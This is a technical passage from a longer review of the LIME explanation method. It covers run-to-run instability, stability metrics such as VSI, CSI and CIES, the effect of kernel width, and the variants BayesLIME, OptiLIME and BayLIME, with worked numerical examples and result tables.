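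For the point in leaf 5, Zhang and colleagues cut the sampling spread to a tenth. With the random forest, LIME then picked up the three locally active features and dropped a splitting feature it had chosen before. With the gradient-boosted model, it also recovered much of the local signal, but that splitting feature still appeared in some runs. This shows that the models had learned the local rule in leaf 5 and that the wide sampling had hidden it. LIME's first answer was in a sense correct for the wide region it sampled, but wrong as an explanation of what mattered near the point. *Regional Explanations* (2026) again found that LIME struggles to detect the locally important variables of a model made of separate pieces.

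Zhang and colleagues also tested LIME on text. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model based on word frequencies, to separate newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography, and it was 92% accurate. For one post, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in all 100 runs. For another, only one of the frequently chosen words, "information", was related to the topic. They concluded that the classifier looks credible on the first post but not on the second.

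The stability of the first post's word list is no reason to trust the classifier's prediction. Sternlight is a surname and Netcom was an internet provider, so two of the three words probably identify a frequent poster. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned in 2016 that newsgroup classifiers learn the names of prolific posters and that this doesn't generalise. LIME may well have described the classifier correctly on both posts. If so, the stable list revealed a flaw in the classifier.

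Zhang and colleagues' last test concerned COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They had no access to COMPAS, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk labels and explained two "high risk" cases. They called the explanations trustworthy because the chosen features hardly varied between runs and were the same for both cases, including race and age. But neither kind of consistency would have exposed the error in their tree data, where LIME favoured the same splitting features across runs and leaves. The COMPAS result is a reason to investigate the score further, as they suggest, but not evidence that LIME found the right local features.

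### Measuring the instability

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two indices that a user can compute by running LIME several times on the same input. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the number of features that two runs share, divided by K and averaged over all pairs of runs. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the coefficients, using a 95% confidence interval around each one. For each feature, it computes the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, then averages these shares over all features. Both indices range from 0 to 100%.

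Suppose that three runs explain a loan decision with K = 3 and give these intervals:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Overlapping pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.23 | 3 of 3 |
| Age | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.13 | 0.14 to 0.18 | 1 of 3 |
| Debt | −0.09 to −0.05 | −0.04 to 0.00 | not selected | 0 of 1 |
| Job | not selected | not selected | 0.03 to 0.07 | no pair |

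Runs 1 and 2 share all three features, and each shares two with run 3. The VSI is therefore (1 + 2/3 + 2/3)/3, or 78%. The CSI is (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or 44%. It excludes the job, which appears only in run 3 and so has no pair to compare.

The CSI can be high even when the coefficients are very noisy. If the intervals are accurate, those from two independent runs overlap more than 99% of the time, however wide they are. A run with 50 samples has wide intervals, so the index can approach 100% while the coefficients vary a lot. A high CSI therefore means little unless the intervals are also narrow, although a low one is still a clear warning.

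Visani and colleagues applied both indices to a gradient-boosted model of Italian loan applicants, with ten runs and seven features. Under one choice of kernel width and ridge penalty, the explanations agreed and made financial sense. Under another, they differed from run to run. The calculation took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. They caution that agreement between runs doesn't make an explanation faithful to the model. (*OptiLIME* (2020) uses the same indices to choose the kernel width.)

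Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) address near-ties directly in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They run an explainer 50 times to estimate the distribution of each feature's coefficient, then measure the distance between two distributions, which is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. For two normal distributions with equal spread, the distance is 0.55 if their means are one standard deviation apart and 0.98 if they are four apart. An explanation is k-stable if the top k features are all separated by at least a chosen threshold, so k is how far down the list the user can trust the order.

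Conti and colleagues used this to compare LIME with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. They explained 50 cases from each of four datasets. With a random forest, LIME's reliable list was shorter than SHAP's in every case on two datasets. On the other two, it was at least as long in 36% and 16% of cases. LIME's features were generally better separated near the top of the list than further down.

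At the default 5,000 samples, the highest-ranked features can be quite stable between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) repeatedly ran LIME on a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, using 12 features. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, and the median overlap of the top three features was 100%. Patel turned off the division of numerical columns into ranges, so the default settings for tables might give different results. For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compared ten LIME runs on each of 100 images and found an average agreement of 0.889 in the ranking of the top ten patches, where 1 is complete agreement.

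Stability also depends on the black-box model, so a stability figure from one model is a poor guide to another. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) measured LIME's stability with the VSI on models that analyse sequences of events. LIME became less stable as the sequences grew longer, with a correlation of −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model.

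### Fixed seeds, larger samples and error bars

The easiest response is to fix the random seed, which is useful for keeping an audit record and for comparing two versions of a model. When Patel grouped ages into ten equal ranges before passing them to the model, the age coefficient changed by a median of 0.0001 with the seed held fixed. Changing only the seed moved it by 0.0023, so comparing runs with different seeds would have hidden the effect of the grouping.

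Fixing the seed doesn't make the explanation more accurate, though. In the breast cancer example, 5 of the 20 runs put a different feature first, and a user who had fixed one of those seeds would have seen that feature first every time. A user should therefore try a few seeds before fixing one. Fixing the seed also lets a company try several seeds and report only the explanation it prefers.

Drawing more samples reduces the noise, but slowly. The standard deviation of a coefficient is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many queries. Ribeiro and colleagues needed ten minutes to explain each prediction of Inception, an image network, so halving the noise would take about forty minutes per explanation. Averaging several runs takes about as much computation as one large run. DLIME replaces the random draws with training data,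 but this causes other problems.

Slack and colleagues' BayesLIME estimates the noise in LIME's explanations without reducing it. It treats the surrogate as a Bayesian regression in which each black-box output equals the surrogate's prediction plus a normally distributed error, and it allows larger errors for samples farther from the input being explained. With the same kernel, its central estimates equal LIME's coefficients, but it adds a credible interval for each one, a range that contains the true coefficient with, say, 95% probability. (BayLIME is a separate method that incorporates prior knowledge.) In one COMPAS case, the intervals overlapped at 100 samples, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. At 2,000 samples, they were narrow enough to show that it was the defendant being female.

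Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by computing them from 100 samples and comparing them with the coefficients from 10,000. Across tables, photographs and handwritten digits, the 95% intervals contained those coefficients 91.4% to 97.2% of the time. Intervals this accurate can also tell a user in advance how many samples to draw. If W is the acceptable error on either side of a coefficient, rearranging the variance formula gives the total for a 95% interval:

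n = 4s² × (1.96/W)² / π̄

In the formula, W is the distance from the centre of the interval to one end, although Slack and colleagues call it the width. Suppose a pilot run of 200 samples gives s² = 0.0625 and an average weight of 0.5. An error of 0.02 then requires about 4,800 samples, or 4,600 more, and an error of 0.01 requires about 19,200 in total. For images of the digit 4, the estimated number of additional samples ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter ones, so a fixed default draws more samples than some inputs need and too few for others.

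BayesLIME can save some of these queries by generating candidate samples and favouring those where the surrogate's prediction is least certain. On photographs of French bulldogs, this method came close to the 10,000-sample explanation after 300 queries, while random sampling needed more than 450 to get equally close.

The "true" coefficient here is the one LIME would reach with unlimited samples. It belongs to the best linear surrogate, which may still describe the black-box model badly, as Slack and colleagues acknowledge. For the "exactly one" model, both coefficients are zero under equal weights, and BayesLIME would put narrow intervals around them given enough samples. Only BayesLIME's separate estimate of the surrogate's error would show the poor fit, because it would stay large however many samples BayesLIME drew.

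## Do similar inputs get similar explanations?

Run-to-run instability shrinks as LIME draws more samples, but input sensitivity can remain even with unlimited samples. One example comes from the ranges that LIME uses for tables. Suppose the earlier model, which divides an applicant's age by 100, is explained using four age ranges whose averages in the training data are 25, 34, 44 and 61. The third range covers ages above 38 and up to 52. With unlimited samples, the coefficient for an applicant's range is the average score inside it minus the average score in the other three. For a 39-year-old this is 0.44 − 0.40 = +0.04. For a 38-year-old, who is in the second range, it is 0.34 − 0.43 = −0.09. The coefficient changes sign, although the model's score differs by only 0.01. Both coefficients are correct, but each compares a different range with the rest.

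### The largest ratio nearby

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that an explanation should stay roughly constant around an input, since people may want to apply it to neighbouring cases. To measure this, they used a local version of Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. If e(x) is the list of coefficients for input x, their estimate is

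L̂(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where the maximum runs over all inputs x′ within a distance ε of x, and the bars stand for Euclidean length. Suppose two inputs differ by 0.03 in one feature and 0.04 in another, so they are 0.05 apart. If LIME returns the coefficients (0.30, 0.10) for one and (0.18, 0.26) for the other, the explanations are √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.20 apart. The ratio is 4, and L̂ is at least that high.

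Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the ratio only to compare methods, because no single value is ideal and a reasonable one depends on the purpose of the explanation. For LIME on tabular data, the ratio has no upper limit near the edge of a range. In the age example, it is 0.13 for applicants aged 38 and 39, and 1.3 for applicants aged 38 and 38.1.

They set ε to 0.1 and used an optimiser to search for the worst neighbour. LIME is slow, so the optimiser could try only 40 candidates per input for it. For COMPAS, where most columns are categories, they instead compared about 600 real test cases with each other.

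On synthetic data with two features, LIME's explanations of a linear support vector machine were stable, but those of a small neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring points. With a random forest on the Boston housing data, two almost identical cases received clearly different explanations. In a test on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, slight noise hardly changed the predicted probability but drastically changed LIME's explanation. Under worst-case changes to the image, LIME was the most sensitive of the methods compared. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attributed this to LIME's use of image patches. LIME computes the patches anew for each image, so noise can also move their borders.

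They didn't report how much LIME varies on an unchanged input, and dividing by a small distance between inputs magnifies that variation. If each of ten coefficients has a standard deviation of 0.007, two runs on the same input typically end up about 0.03 apart. For inputs 0.01 apart, noise alone produces a ratio of about 3, and searching for the maximum ratio tends to select neighbours where the noise happened to be large.

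### Small edits to text

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, did include such a baseline. They replaced a few words in a text with words of similar meaning, required the predicted class to stay the same, and measured how far LIME's top words moved in the ranking. They tracked the top five words for film reviews, three for descriptions of symptoms and two for tweets. The classifiers were three BERT-family language models with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of about 0.9 or higher.

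The table compares rerunning LIME on the unchanged text with running it after two kinds of edit, random replacements and replacements that a search selected because they changed the explanation. The search did not replace the top words.

| Texts (average length) | Classifier | Unchanged text | Random edits | Searched edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (230 words) | DistilBERT | 4.92 | 5.90 | 10.43 |
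| | BERT | 5.66 | 6.80 | 11.44 |
| | RoBERTa | 5.90 | 7.33 | 12.65 |
| Symptoms (29 words) | DistilBERT | 1.30 | 1.72 | 3.95 |
| | BERT | 1.65 | 2.49 | 4.75 |
| | RoBERTa | 3.09 | 3.66 | 6.11 |
| Tweets (11 words) | DistilBERT | 0.53 | 1.31 | 2.02 |
| | BERT | 0.55 | 1.38 | 2.10 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.44 | 0.99 | 1.56 |

On average across the classifiers, rerunning LIME on unchanged text kept 83% of the top words for reviews, 83% for symptoms and 90% for tweets. After edits found by search, 73%, 71% and 73% of the top words remained. In one description of symptoms, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" from third place to eleventh, while the classifier still predicted peptic ulcers.

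On film reviews, random edits moved the top words only 20% to 24% more than rerunning LIME on the unedited text. Someone who rewords a review and sees a new ranking is therefore mostly seeing sampling noise. Random edits had a larger effect on tweets, but Burger and colleagues allowed up to three replacements in about eleven words, so those edits were not small.

They limited the noise by choosing sample sizes beyond which further samples made little difference (4,500 for reviews, 2,500 for symptoms and 1,500 for tweets). They argue that using 500 samples, as some earlier work did, greatly exaggerates LIME's instability. The searched edits still have an advantage over the baseline, because a search that keeps the most changed explanation also keeps the noise that helped to change it. A fairer baseline would rerun LIME on the unchanged text as many times as the search tried an edit, and keep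 the most different result.

The edited texts also read less naturally. By a language model's measure, the reviews and tweets were about twice as surprising as before, and the symptom descriptions three to four times as surprising. However, the edited texts scored 0.88 to 0.91 for similarity in meaning to the originals, where 1 is identical.

### How the measure changes the verdict

There are many ways to score the similarity of two ranked lists, and they can disagree completely. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, give an example from a description of heartburn in which "vomit" became "puked" and "lot" became "lots". These were the top six words before and after:

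| Rank | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn (1.77) | heartburn (2.16) |
| 2 | eat (0.59) | choking (0.35) |
| 3 | vomit (0.35) | puked (0.34) |
| 4 | choking (0.26) | eat (0.33) |
| 5 | feel (0.17) | like (0.11) |
| 6 | lot (0.15) | pain (0.09) |

On the full lists, their version of Kendall's tau gives a similarity of 0.10, and a weighted Jaccard index gives 0.90. Their tau counts the positions at which both lists have the same word, and among the top six only "heartburn" is in the same position on both. The Jaccard index weights shared words by their original coefficients, so it is high as long as "heartburn" stays on the list.

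An exact-match measure also counts the edit itself as instability, because "vomit" can't appear in the explanation of a text that no longer contains it. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives partial credit when a replacement is close in meaning to the original word. The table gives the share of texts for which a search could reduce the similarity to 50%, before and after this correction. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the top word, then the top two, the top three and so on, and a setting controls how much weight the first few ranks get.

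| Measure | Tweets, exact match | Tweets, synonyms credited | Symptoms, exact match | Symptoms, synonyms credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| RBO, top-heavy (0.5) | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, more even (0.9) | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

The share of explanations counted as unstable also depends on the similarity cut-off. For tweets, the share under the uncorrected Jaccard index was 2% when similarity had to fall to 30%, and 100% when it only had to fall to 60%. Burger and colleagues attribute Kendall's near-perfect detection rate to LIME's sampling noise, which makes the measure useless for this purpose.

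The correction for synonyms may go too far. It scores them by how close two words are in a word embedding, which places words according to the contexts they appear in, and embeddings give even unrelated words some similarity. The top-heavy RBO is the most informative row because crediting synonyms does not change it at this cut-off. By that measure, a search could substantially change the explanation for between a quarter and two fifths of the texts.

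### Ordinary errors in business data

A worst-case search says little about everyday errors such as a rounded income. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES) for that purpose. For each case, they make 20 copies and add random noise to every numerical value, with a standard deviation of 3% of the value. Categories stay as they are. The index is

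CIES = max(0, 1 − average weighted change / weighted size of the original explanation)

The weights are proportional to 1/rank, so the top feature counts twice as much as the second. If the original coefficients are 0.30, −0.20 and 0.10, and a noisy copy gives 0.27, −0.16 and 0.13, the weighted change is 14% of the weighted size, so that copy alone would give a CIES of 0.86.

The table shows the average scores for LIME and SHAP on models that predict which customers will leave, which loans will go bad and which employees will quit.

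| Black-box model | LIME, customers | LIME, loans | LIME, employees | SHAP, customers | SHAP, loans | SHAP, employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| XGBoost | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| LightGBM | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| CatBoost | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

On the employee data, LightGBM matches the random forest under SHAP but has the lowest score of all the models under LIME. This contradicts the conclusion by Văduva and colleagues that the models compare in much the same way under both methods. The SHAP values here are exact for tree models and involve no sampling, so LightGBM's low LIME score is probably due more to LIME than to the model.

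It is unclear how much of the loss comes from input sensitivity, because there is no baseline for how much LIME's explanations vary when the inputs stay the same. LIME groups values into ranges by default, and a 3% error rarely moves a value into another range. If the default was used, most of the loss would be run-to-run noise. When all features count equally, LightGBM's score on the employee data falls to 0.05, so the coefficients changed by almost as much as their total size. The noise added to the inputs may also be less realistic than it sounds, because the published algorithm scales the columns first, and 3% of a scaled income isn't 3% of the income.

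### Is it the explanation or the model?

Similar inputs can correctly get different explanations. If a model judges applicants over 45 by income and younger ones by debt, applicants aged 44 and 46 should get different explanations. A method that returned the same list for everyone would have a perfect L̂ of zero but would be wrong for some applicants. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this objection themselves and answer that how stable explanations should be depends on their purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic behaviour, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs explanations at least as stable as the model, and perhaps more so.

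*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that whether similar inputs get similar explanations depends on both the model and the explainer, at least for C-LIME, a continuous variant of LIME. The Lipschitz constant of C-LIME's explanations, which limits how fast they can change as the input changes, is the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the perturbed samples. Doubling the steepest gradient or halving the spread doubles this limit.

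The objection that LIME explains similar inputs differently is weak for tabular data under the default settings. Applicants aged 44 and 46 fall into the same age range, so with unlimited samples they get the same explanation, even though the model's prediction changes abruptly at 45. LIME misses that change, but its explanation jumps at 38, a boundary between ranges, where the prediction has no such change.

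The objection is stronger for text. Suppose an edit leaves the number of distinct words unchanged and LIME deletes the same positions from both versions. LIME's coefficients are additive over models, so the difference between the two explanations is what LIME would return for the difference between the two sets of scores. With unlimited samples, an edit can therefore change the coefficients of other words only if the model scores the altered copies differently. If a model simply adds up separate contributions from words, replacing "gets" can't change the coefficient of "joint". But many altered copies lack half their words, so the model may score the two complete texts alike and only the fragments differently.

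The text experiments can't show which of these happened. Burger and colleagues required the predicted class to stay the same, but not its probability, which could have fallen from 0.95 to 0.60. They list the black-box model's influence as an open question. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) avoids the problem by explaining logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose true contributions are available. In that study, LIME was the least robust of three methods but also the most accurate, so a low robustness score doesn't by itself show that LIME's explanations are worse.

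To separate the causes, an experiment could first rerun LIME on the unchanged input. If the reruns differ as much as the explanations of the two inputs do, sampling noise is enough to account for the change, and a larger sample should shrink it. For tabular data, the next step is to turn off the division of feature values into ranges. If the change then disappears, it came from the two inputs falling on opposite sides of a range's edge.

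For text, a few direct queries can test whether the model treats the two descriptions differently. In the symptom example, one would delete "joint" from both the original and edited descriptions and record how far the probability of peptic ulcers falls each time. Suppose it falls by 0.20 in the original. If it falls by only 0.05 in the edited version, the model relies less on the word there, and LIME's lower ranking is correct. If it falls by 0.20 again, the model's use of "joint" in the full text hasn't changed, and the words that now rank above it need the same test.

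## How much does the kernel width decide?

The kernel width ν sets how fast an altered copy loses weight as it becomes less like the original. If a text model adds up separate contributions from words, as in the five-word review, a linear surrogate fits it exactly in any neighbourhood, so every width gives the same coefficients, apart from sampling noise and the small ridge penalty. The width matters when the effect of one word depends on other words. Each coefficient is then an average over copies that lack different combinations of those other words, and ν determines which copies carry the most weight.

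Mardaoui and Garreau call the width the main free parameter of LIME and find its default for text unsatisfactory in many respects.

### Too wide and too narrow

Garreau and von Luxburg describe both extremes for tabular data. With a very wide kernel, all samples get about equal weight, so the surrogate has to approximate f over the whole region that LIME samples, which it can't do if f is complicated. With a very narrow kernel, only samples very close to the original get any real weight. These match it in every column, so every on/off variable is always 1. A regression can't estimate the effect of a variable that never changes, and the surrogate shrinks to a constant.

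Text has the same two extremes, and the kernel formula shows what happens between them. The table gives the effective sample size, (Σπ)²/Σπ², and the weighted average share of words missing from a sample. The figures are calculated from the formula and hold for long texts.

| Width ν | Effective sample, share of n | Effective sample for n = 5,000 | Words missing, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
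| 0.05 | 17% | 840 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 1,590 | 14% |
| 0.25 (default) | 66% | 3,310 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 4,580 | 42% |
| Very wide | 100% | 5,000 | 50% |

At the default kernel width, LIME's explanation of a long review mostly describes how the model scores versions of the review with almost a third of the words removed, which is a broad interpretation of "local".

A narrower kernel costs more than the effective sample size suggests. At ν = 0.05, each word is present in about 92% of the weighted data, which leaves few cases that show what happens without it. If the surrogate's errors stay the same size, the standard deviation of a coefficient is nearly three times as large at 0.05 as at 0.25, whereas the effective sample sizes alone would suggest twice as large. (The errors usually shrink in a smaller neighbourhood, which offsets part of this.)

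Theory shows that narrow kernels need more samples but not how many, so it is little help in finding the lower limit. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's text coefficients stabilize once the number of samples n is large enough, but their proof requires an n that contains the factor e^(10/ν²). This factor alone is about 10⁶⁹ at the default width and about 10⁴³⁴ at ν = 0.1. The bound is far larger than necessary, since results from 5,000 samples already agreed well with the theory in their experiments.

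### How a relevant column gets a coefficient of zero

Garreau and von Luxburg derived an exact formula for tabular data when f is linear. Their variant of LIME measures distance on the raw values, while the software measures it between the 0/1 rows.

Suppose LIME draws the values of one column from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the explained value is ξ. Once the kernel has weighted the samples, their values again follow a normal distribution, with

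mean μ̃ = (ν²μ + σ²ξ) / (ν² + σ²) and variance σ̃² = ν²σ² / (ν² + σ²)

A narrow kernel puts μ̃ close to ξ, and a wide one puts it close to μ. Let q₋ and q₊ be the edges of the range that contains ξ, and let α be the weighted share of samples inside it. If f has slope a in this column, the coefficient with unlimited samples is

β = −aθ / (α(1 − α)), where θ = σ̃ [φ((q₊ − μ̃)/σ̃) − φ((q₋ − μ̃)/σ̃)]

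and φ is the standard normal density. The formula looks forbidding, but it equals the slope times a difference between two averages:

β = a × (average value inside the range − average value outside it)

Both averages use the kernel's weights. If the column has no effect on f, a is 0, so the coefficient is correctly 0. But the difference between the averages can also be 0, which makes the coefficient 0 even when the column does affect f.

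This happens when μ̃ lies exactly in the middle of the range, because φ then has the same value at both edges. Take a column with mean 0 and variance 1, an explained value of 0.5, and the quartile from 0 to 0.674. The middle of that range is 0.337, and μ̃ is 0.5/(1 + ν²). The two are equal when ν² is 0.483, so the coefficient vanishes at ν ≈ 0.69. For a slope of 1, the formula gives these coefficients:

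| Width ν | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 |
| 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 1 | +0.13 |
| 2 | +0.32 |
| Very wide | +0.43 |

The model is the same straight line at every kernel width, but the sign changes because the comparison group changes. With a narrow kernel, most of the outside samples that still carry weight lie just above 0.674, the nearer edge of the range, where f is higher than it is inside the range. With a wide kernel, the outside samples also include all the values below 0, so their average f is lower than the average inside the range.

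For a normally distributed column cut into quartiles, the formula allows the coefficient to vanish only when the explained value lies in one of the two middle quartiles and is farther from the mean than the middle of that quartile's range. About 24% of values meet these conditions. Their critical width is always below one standard deviation of the column, so a wide kernel avoids the problem in this variant.

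Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect on f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, the model discussed earlier. When they lowered ν from 1 to 0.53, the second column's coefficient dropped to zero but the first column's did not, so the kernel was still wide enough to estimate a nonzero coefficient. More samples would only bring the second column's estimate closer to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg also point out that someone could cause this deliberately. For example, a lender could look for a width that removes a particular column from an explanation.

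### Does this happen in the software?

For a linear f, the kernel width does not change the coefficients. The software measures distance by counting the columns in which a sample doesn't match the original, so within a column all values outside the original's range have the same weight. The averages inside and outside the range are therefore the same at every width, and the coefficient in the example above is always +0.43. Because LIME draws the columns independently, the same reasoning covers any f that adds up separate contributions from columns, provided that the ridge penalty is negligible.

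Interactions bring the width back in. Suppose a fraud model scores an order 1 if exactly one of two columns, price and weight, lies in the same quartile as in the explained order, and 0 otherwise. The explained order itself scores 0. Let p be the weighted share of samples that match it in weight:

p = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 e^(−1/(2ν²)))

LIME's coefficient for the price is then 1 − 2p. It is −0.42 at ν = 0.5, zero at about 0.67, and +0.32 at 1.06, the default for two columns. As in the earlier two-word example, the negative sign is correct close to the original. At the default width the sign is positive because most samples differ from the order in weight, and among those a matching price raises the score.

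*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), a later paper by Garreau and von Luxburg, studies a version of LIME very close to the default software and covers more types of model, including decision trees. According to Mardaoui and Garreau, it found good properties too, but again found features that cancel out under some settings and coefficients that vary with the width. The fraud example shows how a tree can behave this way, although a linear model can't.

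### A word that changes sign, and a rule that LIME overlooks

For text, Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one document against the kernel width ν. The coefficient was negative at ν ≈ 0.1 and positive above 0.2, which includes the default of 0.25. LIME would therefore show "came" raising the score at the default width but lowering it at a width near 0.1.

Each sign may fairly describe its own neighbourhood. The weighted samples lack about 14% of their words at ν = 0.1 and about 25% at ν = 0.2. If "came" has a different effect once its context is gone, its average effect can change sign between the two widths. The plot alone doesn't show which sign should matter to a reader of the complete text.

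Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, tested LIME on data where they knew which columns mattered. They generated 400 cases with three columns, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The label is 1 if the first two columns both exceed −1/3. The third column has no effect. When the second column is below −1/3, changing the first cannot alter the label, so the first column is locally irrelevant.

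Bladen and colleagues trained a random forest on these data and explained its predictions with LIME at the default width. The first column's importance looked the same in the region where the column matters and the region where it doesn't. The second column exceeds −1/3 in two thirds of the data, and a wide kernel gives those cases enough weight to make the first column look important everywhere. They then scaled each method's largest value to 1 and averaged the first column's importance where it should be zero. The average was 0.41 for LIME, 0.23 for SHAP and 0.01 for their own method, CLIQUE. They designed CLIQUE to return zero in this situation, so the comparison favours it, and they say the comparison is not a general ranking.

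Bladen and colleagues then set LIME's width to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 times the median distance between data points. The smaller widths recovered the difference between the regions more clearly. This agrees with the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which narrower sampling brought out the locally active features. LIME can therefore find this kind of local structure, but its default width hides it here. Bladen and colleagues could recognise the better widths only because they had written the rule themselves. With a real model, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, and they know of no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width without it.

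### OptiLIME: as wide as a target fit allows

*OptiLIME* chooses a kernel width without a known correct explanation to check it against. The user sets a target for R², which measures the surrogate's fit, and the method looks for the largest width that still reaches it.

The reasoning is that a narrower kernel should improve the fit, because a smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch. But it should also make the explanations vary more between runs, because a regression estimates a slope less precisely when its data points are close together. The largest width that meets the target should therefore give the most stable explanation with an acceptable fit.

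The paper checks this on a toy model, a fifth-degree polynomial with one input, fitted to 20 points from the curve x·sin(x) + 10. As the width grew, R² fell and the Coefficients Stability Index rose, with some noise in both. The pattern held for every point in the toy dataset.

To find the width, OptiLIME scores each candidate by its R². If R² is at or below the target, the score is R². If R² is above the target, the score is (2 × target) − R². With a target of 0.9, an R² of 0.85 scores 0.85 and an R² of 0.97 scores 0.83, so a width with an R² of exactly 0.9 scores highest. Bayesian optimisation, a search method suited to noisy functions, tries some random widths first and then concentrates on promising ones.

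*OptiLIME*'s main application is a gradient-boosted model of the risk of death over twenty years, trained on 79 features of 14,407 people in an American health survey. The paper explains the predictions for two of these people, with a target fit of 0.9. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. The 49-year-old needed a narrower kernel to reach the same fit, and the stability indices were lower, probably because the model is more curved around that person. Each search took two minutes or a little more on a laptop, with about 40 runs of LIME per explanation.

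This is useful because it shows how far a linear approximation can extend before it stops matching the model. But the width is correct only relative to the target, and 0.9 is the paper's judgement of what is reasonable. A target of 0.8 would give a wider kernel and might change the coefficients. R² is also calculated on a different set of weighted samples at each width, so a high value at a narrow width doesn't show that the user wants to know about that neighbourhood.

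The method also depends on how LIME codes the features. *OptiLIME* fits the surrogate to actual values, such as age in years, rather than to ranges. With ranges, the search can fail even for a very simple model. Suppose f equals the value of one normally distributed column and the explained value lies in a middle quartile. By the formulas for the default kernel, R² then stays below 10% at every width, far from 0.9. The argument about smooth curves doesn't necessarily apply to gradient-boosted models either. Such a model is a sum of decision trees, so its output changes in steps, and a line doesn't necessarily fit a step better over a smaller region. Two patients provide only weak evidence that the trade-off holds for these models.

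The ridge penalty is harmless at ordinary widths but distorts the coefficients when the kernel is narrow. The sample weights then add up to so little that the penalty dominates the fit and pushes the coefficients towards zero. *OptiLIME* therefore sets the penalty to zero, and anyone who tries narrow widths in the standard software should do the same, even without the search.

### BayLIME: a prior that dampens the effect

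*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same difficulty and quotes a textbook by Christoph Molnar that calls the choice of neighbourhood a "very big and unsolved problem". It tries to reduce the width's influence on the result instead of finding a better width. To do this, it combines LIME's estimate with a prior, which is a guess about the coefficients made before the sampling.

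In the simplest case, with one numerical feature and the same weight w for all samples, the combined coefficient is

[λ / (λ + αwn)] × prior + [αwn / (λ + αwn)] × LIME's estimate

where λ acts as the number of earlier observations behind the prior, and α is high when the surrogate's errors are small. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the formula for tables.) The more weighted data LIME has, the less the prior counts.

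Suppose the prior is +0.30, λ is 200, α is 1 and n is 1,000. A wide kernel with an average weight of 0.5 gives an estimate of +0.20, and a narrow one with an average weight of 0.1 gives −0.10. Combining each estimate with the prior gives coefficients of +0.23 and +0.17. Both are now positive, mainly because the narrow kernel leaves less weighted data, so the prior has more influence on the result.

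Zhao and colleagues tested how much the explanations depend on the kernel width by drawing 5,000 pairs of widths and dividing the change in the explanation by the change in width. They used many samples to keep the noise low. With informative priors, BayLIME's explanations depended clearly less on the width than LIME's. With an uninformative prior, BayLIME was no more robust than LIME, which confirms that the improvement comes entirely from the prior.

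They argue that the prior doesn't depend on the kernel settings. For this experiment, however, they built it by averaging earlier LIME explanations of similar inputs, and those explanations also required a choice of kernel width. If the default width hides a local rule, as it did in the data of Bladen and colleagues, a prior built with that width will carry the mistake into every later explanation, however carefully the user varies ν.

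A prior from a different source is more convincing. In one test, Zhao and colleagues explained image classifiers that had a backdoor, a small pattern that an attacker has trained the model to respond to. They took the prior from NeuralCleanse, a program that tries to reconstruct such patterns. Since they knew where the pattern was, they could score how well each explanation covered it, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

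| Source of the explanation | Overlap, BadNet attack | Overlap, TrojanAttack |
|---|---|---|
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| NeuralCleanse alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |

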